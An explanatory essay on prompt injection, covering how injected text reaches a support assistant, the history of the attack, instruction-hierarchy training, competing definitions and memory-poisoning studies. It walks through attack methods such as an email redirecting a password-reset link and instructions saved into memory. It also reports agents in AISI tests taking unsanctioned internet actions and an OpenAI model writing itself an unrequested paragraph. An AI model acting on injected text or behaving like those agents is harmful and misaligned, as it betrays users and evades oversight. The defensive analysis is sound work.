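# Prompt injection: how it works and how to judge whether the danger is overstated

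## How an injected instruction reaches a language model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An outsider supplies text for the software to work on, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer, and the model follows part of that text as an instruction, even though the outsider has no authority over the application. Anyone who can write a plausible sentence can attempt the attack without a stolen password. The consequences depend on the application. A translation tool might return a silly phrase, while an assistant with access to customer accounts might give a stranger control of one.

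Security writers distinguish two routes. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application's input field. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in content that the application reads for someone else, such as an email, web page or shared document. Some authors also count jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, though a jailbreak doesn't require someone else's application.

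### The parts of a support assistant

Suppose a company runs a customer support assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, drafts replies and can send password-reset links. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains prompt injection with a similar example, an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages.

The assistant is built around a language model, which takes a sequence of text tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Text tokens are words and pieces of words, unrelated to the access tokens that let software act on an account. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed in ordinary use. So the model retains nothing from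 yesterday's emails and has no direct access to the company's database. Its only input is the context, the text that the surrounding software assembles for that response.

The assistant's context begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The developer might use it to state that the assistant works for the company and should help customers who have lost access to their accounts, and to list the operations it can request. The current task, the email and any earlier turns of the exchange come next. The software may also use retrieval, which means it searches a collection of documents, here the company's help pages, and pastes matching passages into the context.

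A language model can only produce text, so developers usually let it act through tool calls. A tool call is a piece of output in a set format that names an operation and gives it a few values. When the software finds one, it runs the operation and adds the result to the context. An agent is a program that works in this loop, with a language model choosing actions and software carrying them out. The support assistant has three tools, which look up a customer, save a draft reply, and send a password-reset link. The reset tool takes a customer number and a destination address, because customers sometimes lose access to their old mailbox.

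### One harmless email

A customer writes that she cannot log in and would like a new link. The assistant handles her message as follows.

1. The mail server passes the message to the assistant's software.
2. The software builds the context. It puts the system prompt first, then a line asking the model to deal with the message, then the email itself with the sender's address.
3. The model generates a tool call for the record that matches that address. The software queries the database and appends the record to the context.
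4. The software runs the model again on the longer context. This time the output is a call to the reset tool, with the customer's number and the address from her record.
5. The software checks that the call has the right format and that the customer number exists. Then it sends the link.
6. A third run of the model yields a polite reply, which the software saves as a draft for a member of staff.

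The third and fifth steps matter most for security. In both, the software acts on a string of generated text as if an authorised employee had made a decision. It can check the form of the call but not the reason for it, because a tool call carries no record of which passage in the context led to it. The call also runs with the permissions of the assistant's service account, which can look up any customer and send any link because it has to serve all customers.

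### The same email with an instruction in it

Now an attacker also writes in to say that he cannot log in. He adds a paragraph, worded like a note from the company's support management, with a request to send the reset link for another customer's account to an address he controls.

The software builds the context as before, pasting in the whole message because it cannot separate the injected paragraph from the complaint around it. The context now contains two passages that read like instructions to the assistant, one from the developer and one from the stranger, and the model calculates its next token from both.

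The model may then generate a call to look up the sender's own record and a draft reply explaining that the company cannot discuss other people's accounts. Or it may generate a call to look up the victim's record, followed by a reset call containing the attacker's address. In the second case, the software finds a well-formed call and a valid customer number, so it sends the link. Every component has worked as its programmer intended, and the log shows an authorised account using an authorised tool.

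Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate permissions, and someone who lacks them gets it to use them on his behalf. Here, the attacker could not query the database or send a reset link, but the assistant could do both. The attack did not change the model's weights, and whether anything else persists depends on what the software saved. A reset tool that could only send links to the address on file would have stopped this attack at the last step, whatever text the model generated.

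This is an indirect injection because the assistant reads mail for the company's staff, and the attacker is just someone who wrote in. If the attacker typed the same paragraph into a chat box on the company's website that used the same assistant, the injection would be direct, though the calculation inside the model would be much the same.

### Where the attack and its name come from

The first known report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the AI safety start-up wrote to OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022 and released its report on 22 September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, also identifies this report as the first and credits it to Jon Cefalu.

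The attack was already public when Preamble released its report. On 11 September Riley Goodside had posted demonstrations with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. He asked the model to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard that request and return a phrase Goodside had chosen, and the model returned the phrase. Goodside then added a warning to his request that the passage might contain tricks of this kind, but the result was the same.

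A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the prank seriously because of how people were building products on GPT-3. They wrote a fixed instruction, added the user's text to the end and sent the combined string to the model, which left every such product open to the same trick. The job site Remoteli.io ran a Twitter bot on GPT-3 that replied cheerfully to posts about remote work, and within the week users found that they could make it post whatever they liked. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people tried it before the bot shut down.

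In all these cases the attacker addressed the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker writes something that the application later retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection. They tested it on a chat application they built with OpenAI models, which had tools to search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. The tools returned material that the researchers had prepared, and the application could not affect any real system. In one test, an incoming email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the same message to them, as a computer worm does.

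Greshake and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was in public use and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They placed instructions in a part of a page that browsers do not display. Bing Chat then coaxed the user, played by the researchers, into giving a name, and offered a link that would have sent the name to an attacker. Text that Bing Chat's filters would have blocked in the chat box got through when it came from the page. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often, because the paper gives no success rates. Its injections against GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes program code, also lost much of their effect when they were placed in a larger program.

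Willison (2023) argued in *Prompt injection* that a user who tricks an application into talking like a pirate does little harm if only that user sees the output. The danger begins when developers connect the model to tools and to other people's text, as they do with the support assistant.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites, and most people in computer security still think of that comparison first. It explains a good deal about prompt injection, but it also wrongly suggests that prompt injection can be cured in the same way.

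Most business software queries its databases in a language called SQL. The support assistant's look-up tool uses it to request the record whose email address equals a certain value. A careless programmer would build that query by pasting the sender's address into a line of SQL. A sender could then supply a quotation mark and a further command instead of an address, and the database would take the quotation mark as the end of the value and run the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder and passes the value separately, so the database only searches for a matching email address, whatever characters the value contains.

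A single message to the support assistant can therefore reach both kinds of system. The sender's address goes to the database through a channel that ensures it is never treated as a command, but the body of the message goes into the model's context, which has no such channel.

In his first post, Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which would let him pass the model its instruction in one parameter and the data in another. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took its instruction and input in separate fields, and injections in the input field still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that an equivalent of the parameterised query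 looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current design of language models.

In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that databases and language models process input differently. A database executes instructions and stores or compares data, and a parameterised query enforces that existing distinction. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without any built-in distinction between instructions and data. Filters, warnings and special training try to add one, but because the underlying technology lacks it, he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

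David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to look for the one correct fix, apply it and consider the matter closed. He would have them treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", limit what it can do when confused, and give up the use case if the company cannot accept the remaining risk. He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time a great many websites depended on SQL and few had taken precautions.

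His claim about permanence is a judgement, and he words it as one. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan go further in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay in Schneier on Security, and call the problem unsolvable. Yet they also concede that nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel could be made immune. The concession is better supported, because there is a sound explanation of why today's models lack the boundary but no proof that a future design must lack it too.

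### What role markers do

In 2022, developers sent their models one undifferentiated block of text. Current models receive a context that special tokens divide into roles. One marker opens the system prompt, another the user's message, and another the output of a tool. Only the software can insert the real markers, so the attacker who writes to the support assistant cannot forge them, but the markers alone do not supply the missing boundary.

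The markers that separate sections of the context do not block an injected instruction, because they are also tokens in the sequence. Training determines how much each token, including the attacker's, influences the model's computation. No separate component blocks text in the tool section from influencing the next tool call.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the models they examined identified a text's role internally more by how it sounded than by the markers around it. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in five different role markers in turn, so that only the marker varied, and used the model's internal activations to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates which role a token belongs to. They then took users' messages from real conversations and put them between the markers for tool output, which is how a planted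 command reaches an agent. In all four models, the probe still classed the messages mainly as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and the probability for tool output never went above 20 percent.

The finding also bears on how models behave. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the wording around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command registered least as user text to 70 percent where it registered most. The four models are open and moderately sized, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

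These results help to settle why models resist some injections. A model might ignore a planted command because its internal state marks the text as coming from a web page, or because the wording resembles attacks in its training data. The first kind of protection would carry over to any new wording, but the second fails once an attacker finds a wording that training did not cover. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely mostly on resemblance. In one of their experiments, a plain hidden command succeeded in at most 2 percent of runs on every model but one, but a less familiar attack on the same task succeeded in 56 to 70 percent.

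This result is awkward for the support assistant because a request for a reset link resembles the company's ordinary mail, while a demand for every password in the database resembles an attack.

### Training a model to rank instructions

To defend the model itself, developers have mainly trained it to give some roles precedence over others. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's system prompt outranks the user, who outranks anything that arrives from a tool. They drew a comparison with operating systems, which let ordinary programs do less than the system's own core, and argued that language models of the time ran every instruction as if it came from the core.

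To train this ranking into GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers generated conversations in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and rewarded the model for responding as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. The model became more resistant to attacks across their tests, including kinds of attack they had left out of the training. It also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

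A model that never followed instructions in emails would be safe from this attack, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring all lower-ranked instructions would make a model much less useful. They nevertheless assumed that a model should ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. A support assistant can't work on that assumption, because its job is to do some of the things customers write in to ask for.

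*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, defines the ranking precisely. The order is system, developer, user, tool. Let B be the set of responses still allowed, which at first contains all possible responses. For each role in that order, let C be the set of responses that its instructions permit. If B and C overlap, B becomes B ∩ C. If they don't, B stays the same and the model should ignore that role's instructions.

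The rule handles the attacker's email well if the developer has written that reset links go only to the address on file. No response can satisfy both that sentence and the attacker's paragraph, so the model should ignore the paragraph. If the developer did not write that sentence, the paragraph may not conflict with anything, and under a literal reading of the definition the model should comply. Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted and would hardly want that outcome, but the definition alone does not prevent it. Much also depends on where the software puts the email. It has the lowest rank in a tool message, but it has a user's rank if the software pastes it into the user's message, as the simplest designs do.

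To train a model to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues had a second model write low-ranked messages designed to make the first one break a high-ranked rule. The second model tested its messages, revised them within a fixed number of tries and submitted the last version. A short program, rather than another model, then checked whether the response had kept the rule. They trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its usefulness declined slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests falling from 71 to 66 percent.

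How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. The trained model got the maximum score on a fixed set of injections against agents, which OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes as similar to one that worked on an older version of its Atlas browser. It did less well against human testers who could revise their attempts in response to the model. Robustness against them rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so the model still broke the higher-ranked rule in 11.8 percent of cases. Someone who writes to a support address is in much the same position as those testers, since he can read the reply, change the wording and send another email.

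## Deciding which attack a claim is about

A failure rate depends on what the testers counted as a successful attack. For the 11.8 percent figure, they counted any break of a higher-ranked rule. A company that runs a support assistant mostly wants to know whether a stranger's email could get the assistant to give away a customer's account. A news story about a chatbot that swore at someone is about something else again. All three are called prompt injection, so anyone judging a claim that the attack is easy or rare has to find out which one the claim is about.

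### Competing definitions

In a March 2024 post, Willison defined prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the developer. If nothing joins the two, he wrote, the attack isn't prompt injection. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the safety filters built into the model. His definition of prompt injection covers the 2022 translation prank and the email that redirects a reset link, but not coaxing a bare model into explaining how to make napalm.

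The best-known list of risks defines prompt injection much more broadly. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, and it puts prompt injection first among the risks for language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and includes direct injections that a user causes by accident. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the August 2026 edition is just as broad and counts any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. Under that definition, a customer may have carried out a prompt injection if she pastes a few lines of French into her complaint and the model writes its whole answer in French.

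OWASP leaves some risks out of its prompt injection category. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists separate entries for data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change the weights the model learns, and for the exposure of hidden context such as a system prompt.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The January 2024 edition has one section on direct prompt injection, which includes jailbreaking, and one on indirect injection. Willison wrote in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”* that this misclassified jailbreaking. NIST classifies the attacks by how the text reaches the model. It therefore groups a user who extracts a forbidden recipe from a chatbot with one who abuses a company's booking system, although only the second has attacked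 somebody's application.

Other people define prompt injection more narrowly than Willison does. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described it as attackers hiding instructions in websites, emails or other sources to trick an agent. Willison called this a good one-sentence explanation, although it seems to exclude the direct injections he had named the attack after.

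Willison has also stretched the term "prompt injection". In June 2024 a developer built a demonstration chatbot that searched the documentation for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered in the character of a gerbil, because the search had retrieved release notes containing an example prompt about a witty gerbil. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection attack, although no one had intended an attack.

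### Nine ways in which injections differ

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a family of attacks and describes each attack along nine dimensions, each with two possible labels. It covers only indirect injection. The table lists the dimensions in plain words, with the labels that seem to fit the attacker's email from the support assistant example.

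| Dimension | The two labels | The reset-link email |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system's policy treats it as untrusted, or as trusted | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One planted text, or several that work together | One text |
| Visibility | The person checking can see the text, or cannot | Visible |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | Readable |
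| Conditionality | Always active, or active only under a stated condition | Always active |
| Agent state | Leaves saved memory and settings alone, or changes them | Leaves them alone |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task, or related | Related |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their details and the wording of its output | Details only |
| Original task | Disrupts it, or lets it finish correctly | Disrupts it |

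The entry for intended effect matters in practice because the injected paragraph changes only the customer number and the address. A monitor that checked only which tools ran, and in what order, would record an ordinary password reset. Chang and colleagues similarly note that an expected call to a payment tool can still send money to the wrong account. If the attacker had asked for his own link as well as the victim's, the last two labels would both change.

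Chang and colleagues label the planted text together with the user's task and the surrounding system, because it is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether there is an attack. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. That instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but just part of the content if the user asked for a summary.

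One of their experiments shows how much a verdict can depend on the kind of injection. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, in which no planted instruction worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Another model then rewrote the cases so that each instruction was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at details. With no added defence, the attack success rate rose from zero to 17.5 percent, or seven of the 40 cases. Someone could cite this experiment to argue either that Luna resists injection or that it doesn't. The sample is small, and the researchers chose Luna partly because it performed well on the original cases, which makes the starting figure look better than it otherwise might.

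The nine dimensions have gaps too. Chang and colleagues exclude direct injection because they treat what the user types as the task. They also chose each dimension because it affects which defences work, so none of the nine covers who is harmed by the attack or how badly, which is the first thing a person weighing the danger needs to know.

### Injection and jailbreaks

Most of the confusion is between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that MITRE ATLAS, another catalogue of attacks on AI systems, follows OWASP in classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. It also notes that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls the two techniques distinct, yet introduces prompt injection with the example of chatbots that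 ignore their guardrails.

The distinction matters because a defence against jailbreaking can be useless against prompt injection. A jailbreaker asks for something forbidden, which gives the model a reason to refuse. An injected instruction may ask for a password-reset link, which is allowed and which the support assistant may send dozens of times a day. Willison gives the example of a detector trained on jailbreaks, which might stop a user who tries to get a napalm recipe through a story about a grandmother but let through an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger.

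Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured something close to this difference. They planted 185 tasks in material that applications were processing. The model's usage policy allowed 86 of the tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and prohibited 99, such as fraud. On Llama3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, the allowed tasks succeeded 48 percent of the time on average and the prohibited ones 13 percent. The overall average, a little under 30 percent, is well below the first rate and well above the second. The researchers also found that five plain ways of introducing the planted task succeeded more often than 16 elaborate ones, mostly borrowed from jailbreaks, at 40 percent against 25.

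The figures in that study suggest that training a model to refuse harmful content gives much less protection when the attacker's request looks innocent. They do not show that an attacker could have taken over an account, because the allowed tasks were mostly harmless and success meant only that the model answered them.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection sometimes overlap. Many chat products keep some of their rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did for its image generator, and a user who persuades the model to ignore those rules is jailbreaking it through an injection. Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so a strict reading of Willison's definition would count most jailbreaks of these products as injections too. Specialists have argued over individual attacks. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes a discussion on X in which Pliny the Prompter,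 who is known for jailbreaks, questioned whether Riley Goodside's new attack using invisible text was prompt injection.

System-prompt disclosure is easier to classify because it is a result, which an attacker can achieve by injection or other means. IBM's example is Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions by typing a request into the chat box. IBM adds that a system prompt may not be sensitive in itself, but an attacker can use it as a template for later attempts.

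Reports of "injection attacks" on identity checks are often about camera-feed injection, in which a fraudster replaces the live camera feed with false video. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't have to involve a language model.

### Cases with no planted instruction from outside

The meaning of "prompt injection" widened again in September 2026, when Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, quoted an OpenAI report on models that had written themselves unrequested instructions and posted it under the heading of self-generated prompt injections.

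The episode involves compaction, a routine used when an agent's context is nearly full. The model writes a summary of the work so far, and the software starts a fresh context from that summary. OpenAI was training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, on a task that involved adding a feature to a web service. The model summarised its work, then added a paragraph in which it claimed that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments.

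When the model resumed, it continued programming and never mentioned the paragraph, and a later summary left it out. OpenAI observed no difference in behaviour in that run. It said such cases were extremely rare and came from a training run separate from the one that produced its GPT-6 Astra model.

The mechanism resembles injection, since text in the context could have steered the model against the developer's wishes. But no outsider wrote the text, and nobody gained access to anything. The problem is how the model behaves, so a company could not reduce it by treating its incoming mail as untrusted.

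An outsider can exploit similar channels, though. In August 2026 Willison described research on the encrypted records of reasoning that AI companies return to customers' software. The researchers got a model to reason about sending data to a remote server, then fed the record of that reasoning to another model. Models seemed much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. "Injection" is the right word for this attack because somebody planted the instruction.

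The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a more serious case with no outside attacker. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 19 instances, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project, and as part of the attempt it hid an instruction for other people's coding agents in a bug report. That instruction was an indirect injection with an AI system as the attacker, but no injection had caused the agent's own behaviour. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

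A case from August 2026 is harder to classify because there was an attacker. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it. He put the success rate at 80 percent. Willison first presented this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment" attack. The outcome could be just as bad for the computer's owner, but a filter for planted instructions would not have caught this attack.

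### Four questions for sorting a case

Readers can sort most reports well enough to compare them by asking who wrote the text that the model followed, who the victim was, whose permissions the attack used, and what the attack was meant to achieve.

If an outsider wrote the text and the model acted on it with somebody else's permissions, the case is prompt injection in the sense that matters most for security. The model is then a confused deputy, as in the support assistant example. If users wrote the text themselves and wanted only an answer that the model's developer forbids, the case is a jailbreak. If no outsider wrote any text, the fault lies in the model or the software around it.

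The car-dealer chatbot is probably the most retold example. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its sales chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted and called the offer binding. He posted the exchange on social media. The chatbot could only produce text, not transfer a car, and no car is known to have been sold at that price.

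Two of the cases that Chang and colleagues classify are very different. In one, a stranger posts a problem report on a public GitHub project, and the owner asks a coding agent to deal with it. An instruction in the report leads the agent to publish material from the owner's private projects. In the other, a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot does so and asks whether the summary helped. Either answer makes Copilot save a malicious instruction to its memory, where it affects later conversations.

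Willison reported another in July 2026. Ayush Paul found that Claude's tool for opening web pages would follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site that led Claude to spell out personal details by choosing one link after another, and recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

The table also includes a plain jailbreak from Willison's account of Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion. A user asked for instructions for making a drug and added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. For the staged attacks, the victim is whoever would be harmed by a real one.

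| Case | Who wrote the text | Victim | Permissions used | Goal | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-dealer chatbot | A customer | The dealer, through embarrassment | None beyond the chat | A joke | Direct injection |
| Bing Chat's instructions | A student | Microsoft | None beyond the chat | Reading the system prompt | Direct injection leading to disclosure |
| Drug-making request | The user | No application or other user | None | Forbidden content | Jailbreak |
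| GitHub problem report | A stranger | The project's owner | The owner's access to private projects | Publishing private material | Indirect injection |
| Einstein document | The document's author | The Copilot user | Copilot's access to its memory | Influence over later answers | Indirect injection, stored |
| Claude's web tool | The website's owner | The Claude user | Claude's access to the user's details and the web | Personal data | Indirect injection |
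| Malicious archive | The attacker, but as code rather than an instruction | The computer's owner | The agent's right to run programs | Running malicious code | Confused environment |
| OpenAI's summaries | The model | Nobody | None beyond the task | None known | Model misbehaviour |
| AISI's agents | The model | Outside developers | Internet access granted by AISI | Solving the exercise | Agent misbehaviour |

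The dealer's chatbot and the GitHub agent both followed an instruction that the developer would have rejected. They differ on the question about permissions, because the customer gained nothing he could use, while the stranger on GitHub gained access to private material. If the dealer had connected the chatbot to a system that issues sales contracts, the dealer could have lost a car to the same customer's instruction.

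Classifying an attack by who wrote the text takes more care when the writer works for the company. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who emails a coworker's assistant from inside the organisation, so the system trusts the message. For this purpose, he still counts as an outsider if the instruction exceeds his authority. For example, an employee who is allowed to request a sales report usually doesn't have permission to reset a customer's password.

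### How a loose definition distorts the count

Suppose the support assistant's filter flags 1,000 messages in a month. In 990 of them, visitors to the website's chat box are trying to make the assistant swear or talk like a pirate. The other ten are emails asking for reset links to other people's accounts. Under OWASP's definition, all 1,000 are attempted prompt injections, and a vendor could advertise that number. A sceptic could point out that nearly all were jokes and conclude that the danger is exaggerated.

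Both would have missed the ten emails. If the filter had blocked all 990 jokes and let the ten emails through, the company could report that the filter stops 99 percent of prompt injections, even though it stopped none of the ones that could give away an account.

The cases in the table show the same effect on a small scale. At least six of the nine fit OWASP's definition, but only three involved an outsider's instruction using somebody else's permissions, so changing the definition cuts the count by at least half. The nine cases were selected deliberately, so these proportions don't apply to attacks in general.

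Incident counts can also be too low. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on raw incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the way incidents are classified could also lower the count. OWASP's list has separate entries for the disclosure of sensitive information and for "excessive agency", which covers damage by applications that give a model too much power. The GitHub case would fit all three entries, so a database that files incidents by their result could record the theft without counting an injection.

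## Finding out whether the model, its stored data or its output changed

Suppose the support assistant has sent a customer's reset link to a stranger, and someone at the company says the model was hacked. If that is literally true, the model itself has changed, and every business that uses the same version may have the same problem. If a paragraph in one email caused the mistake, the model has not changed. The two causes need different repairs, but the faulty tool call looks the same in both cases.

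A short formula shows the difference. Each response is a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the context and the weights:

output ~ p(output | context; weights)

Prompt injection changes the model's context, while data poisoning changes its weights through the training data. Either can make the same bad output more likely. A bad output can also occur without any interference, because the model samples its output from a probability distribution.

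### Four places where a change can sit

| Where the change sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The model generates it from the context and weights | One response, unless someone saves it or acts on it | Whoever reads it or relies on it | Correct it and undo any action |
| Current context | The software pastes in an email, web page or file that contains the attacker's text | Usually until the session ends | The person or company running the session | Start again without the text |
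| Stored data | The software saves the attacker's text, or the attacker edits something the software will read later | Until someone deletes it | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Delete the entry and every copy of it |
| Weights | The developer trains the model on the attacker's material | As long as that version stays in use | Everyone who uses that version, though perhaps only in certain situations | Return to an earlier version or retrain |

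A change to the model, its stored data or its output can spread to the others. If the assistant writes a note in a customer's record and the software pastes that record into next week's context, the output has become stored data. If a developer later trains a model on the company's conversations, stored data can affect the model's weights.

### Repeating the request in a clean session

An investigator can usually find what changed by repeating the request and varying one thing at a time. This requires a log of the full context and a test copy of the assistant whose tools have no real effects.

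1. Run the recorded context again several times on the same version of the model, and count how often the bad tool call comes back.
2. Repeat the request in a clean session. Keep the system prompt, but leave out memory, retrieved documents and earlier turns, and replace the suspicious email with a harmless one.
3. If the bad call disappears, restore the full context and remove one item at a time: the email, the saved memory, then each retrieved document.
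4. If the bad call still appears in the clean session, check the system prompt and any settings files, then try an earlier version of the model.

The item whose removal stops the bad call is the likely source. If no single removal stops it, two items may carry the same instruction, and the investigator can test each item by adding it back to the clean session one at a time. If the call still happens with every item removed, it may come from the weights, or it may be an ordinary mistake that the model has always made.

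One run of each test is not enough. If the bad call appears in 10 percent of runs, the chance that it appears in none of 20 runs is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

A new chat is not necessarily a clean session either. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as placing every saved memory in the context, so a false memory would be in the new chat's context too.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the memory test can reveal. It had a simulated email assistant read one malicious email, then measured whether the assistant leaked the user's personal details 100 harmless sessions later. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type of memory, and in 5 percent without memory. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 15 to 85 percent of runs with memory and in none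 without it.

### When an assistant saves the attacker's text

The attacker in that experiment could only email the user and had no direct access to the assistant's memory. The email contained an instruction to watch for a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and forward what the user wrote about it. When the user asked the assistant to read the inbox, the assistant stored the instruction in its memory. The instruction had no visible effect until the user raised the subject in a later session.

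The high success rates come from a well-prepared attacker. Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and memory design, and they used software to revise each email for up to 40 rounds. They then tested the result on new cases. A stranger who sends one hastily written email would probably do worse.

Pulipaka and colleagues describe how such an attack works in two equations. Let M be the saved memories and U a user's request, including any attached document. W is the process that decides what to save, so the memory after the session is:

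M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

When the user makes a later request U′, a retrieval process R selects memories and the model G generates the response y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attack works only if W saves the attacker's false memory, R selects it, and G acts on it.

To test the first point, the researchers made 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents included news articles, legal filings and program code. Some false memories concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, such as liking a certain brand, and others concerned an agent's actions, such as a standing wish to upload exported files to a certain address. The researchers used language models to develop one reusable wording for the attack, then tried it on six models.

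When the models managed their own memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about preferences and beliefs and 91.5 percent of those about actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 and 6.5 percent, respectively. The attack's wording mattered a great deal, as a simpler version disguised as a user review planted 4.2 percent of the false preferences and beliefs in GPT-5.5 and none in Sonnet.

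Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later points by putting false memories among harmless ones and starting new sessions without the original document. The memory system retrieved at least 90 percent of the false memories when the new request was on a related subject, and 3 to 18 percent when it was not. Agents that had retrieved a related false memory acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of cases. Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in no more than 5 percent of unrelated ones.

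An investigator should therefore repeat the original request and not make up a general test question, which would probably leave the false memory unretrieved.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. They planted the memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 times in Claude and 22 times in Kimi, a Chinese assistant. The live services were therefore vulnerable, but these counts don't measure how often a typical attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

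Saving an injection can also raise its rank in the instruction hierarchy. Das and colleagues note that memory systems may insert saved text at the start of later sessions into the system prompt, which models are trained to trust most. A defence that makes a model distrust emails may then fail to stop an injection that was saved from an email.

Cleaning up depends on the type of memory. If it is a plain list of saved facts, a user can read it and delete the false one. Users may not be able to inspect a searchable store of past conversations, in which case the company has to find the entry for them.

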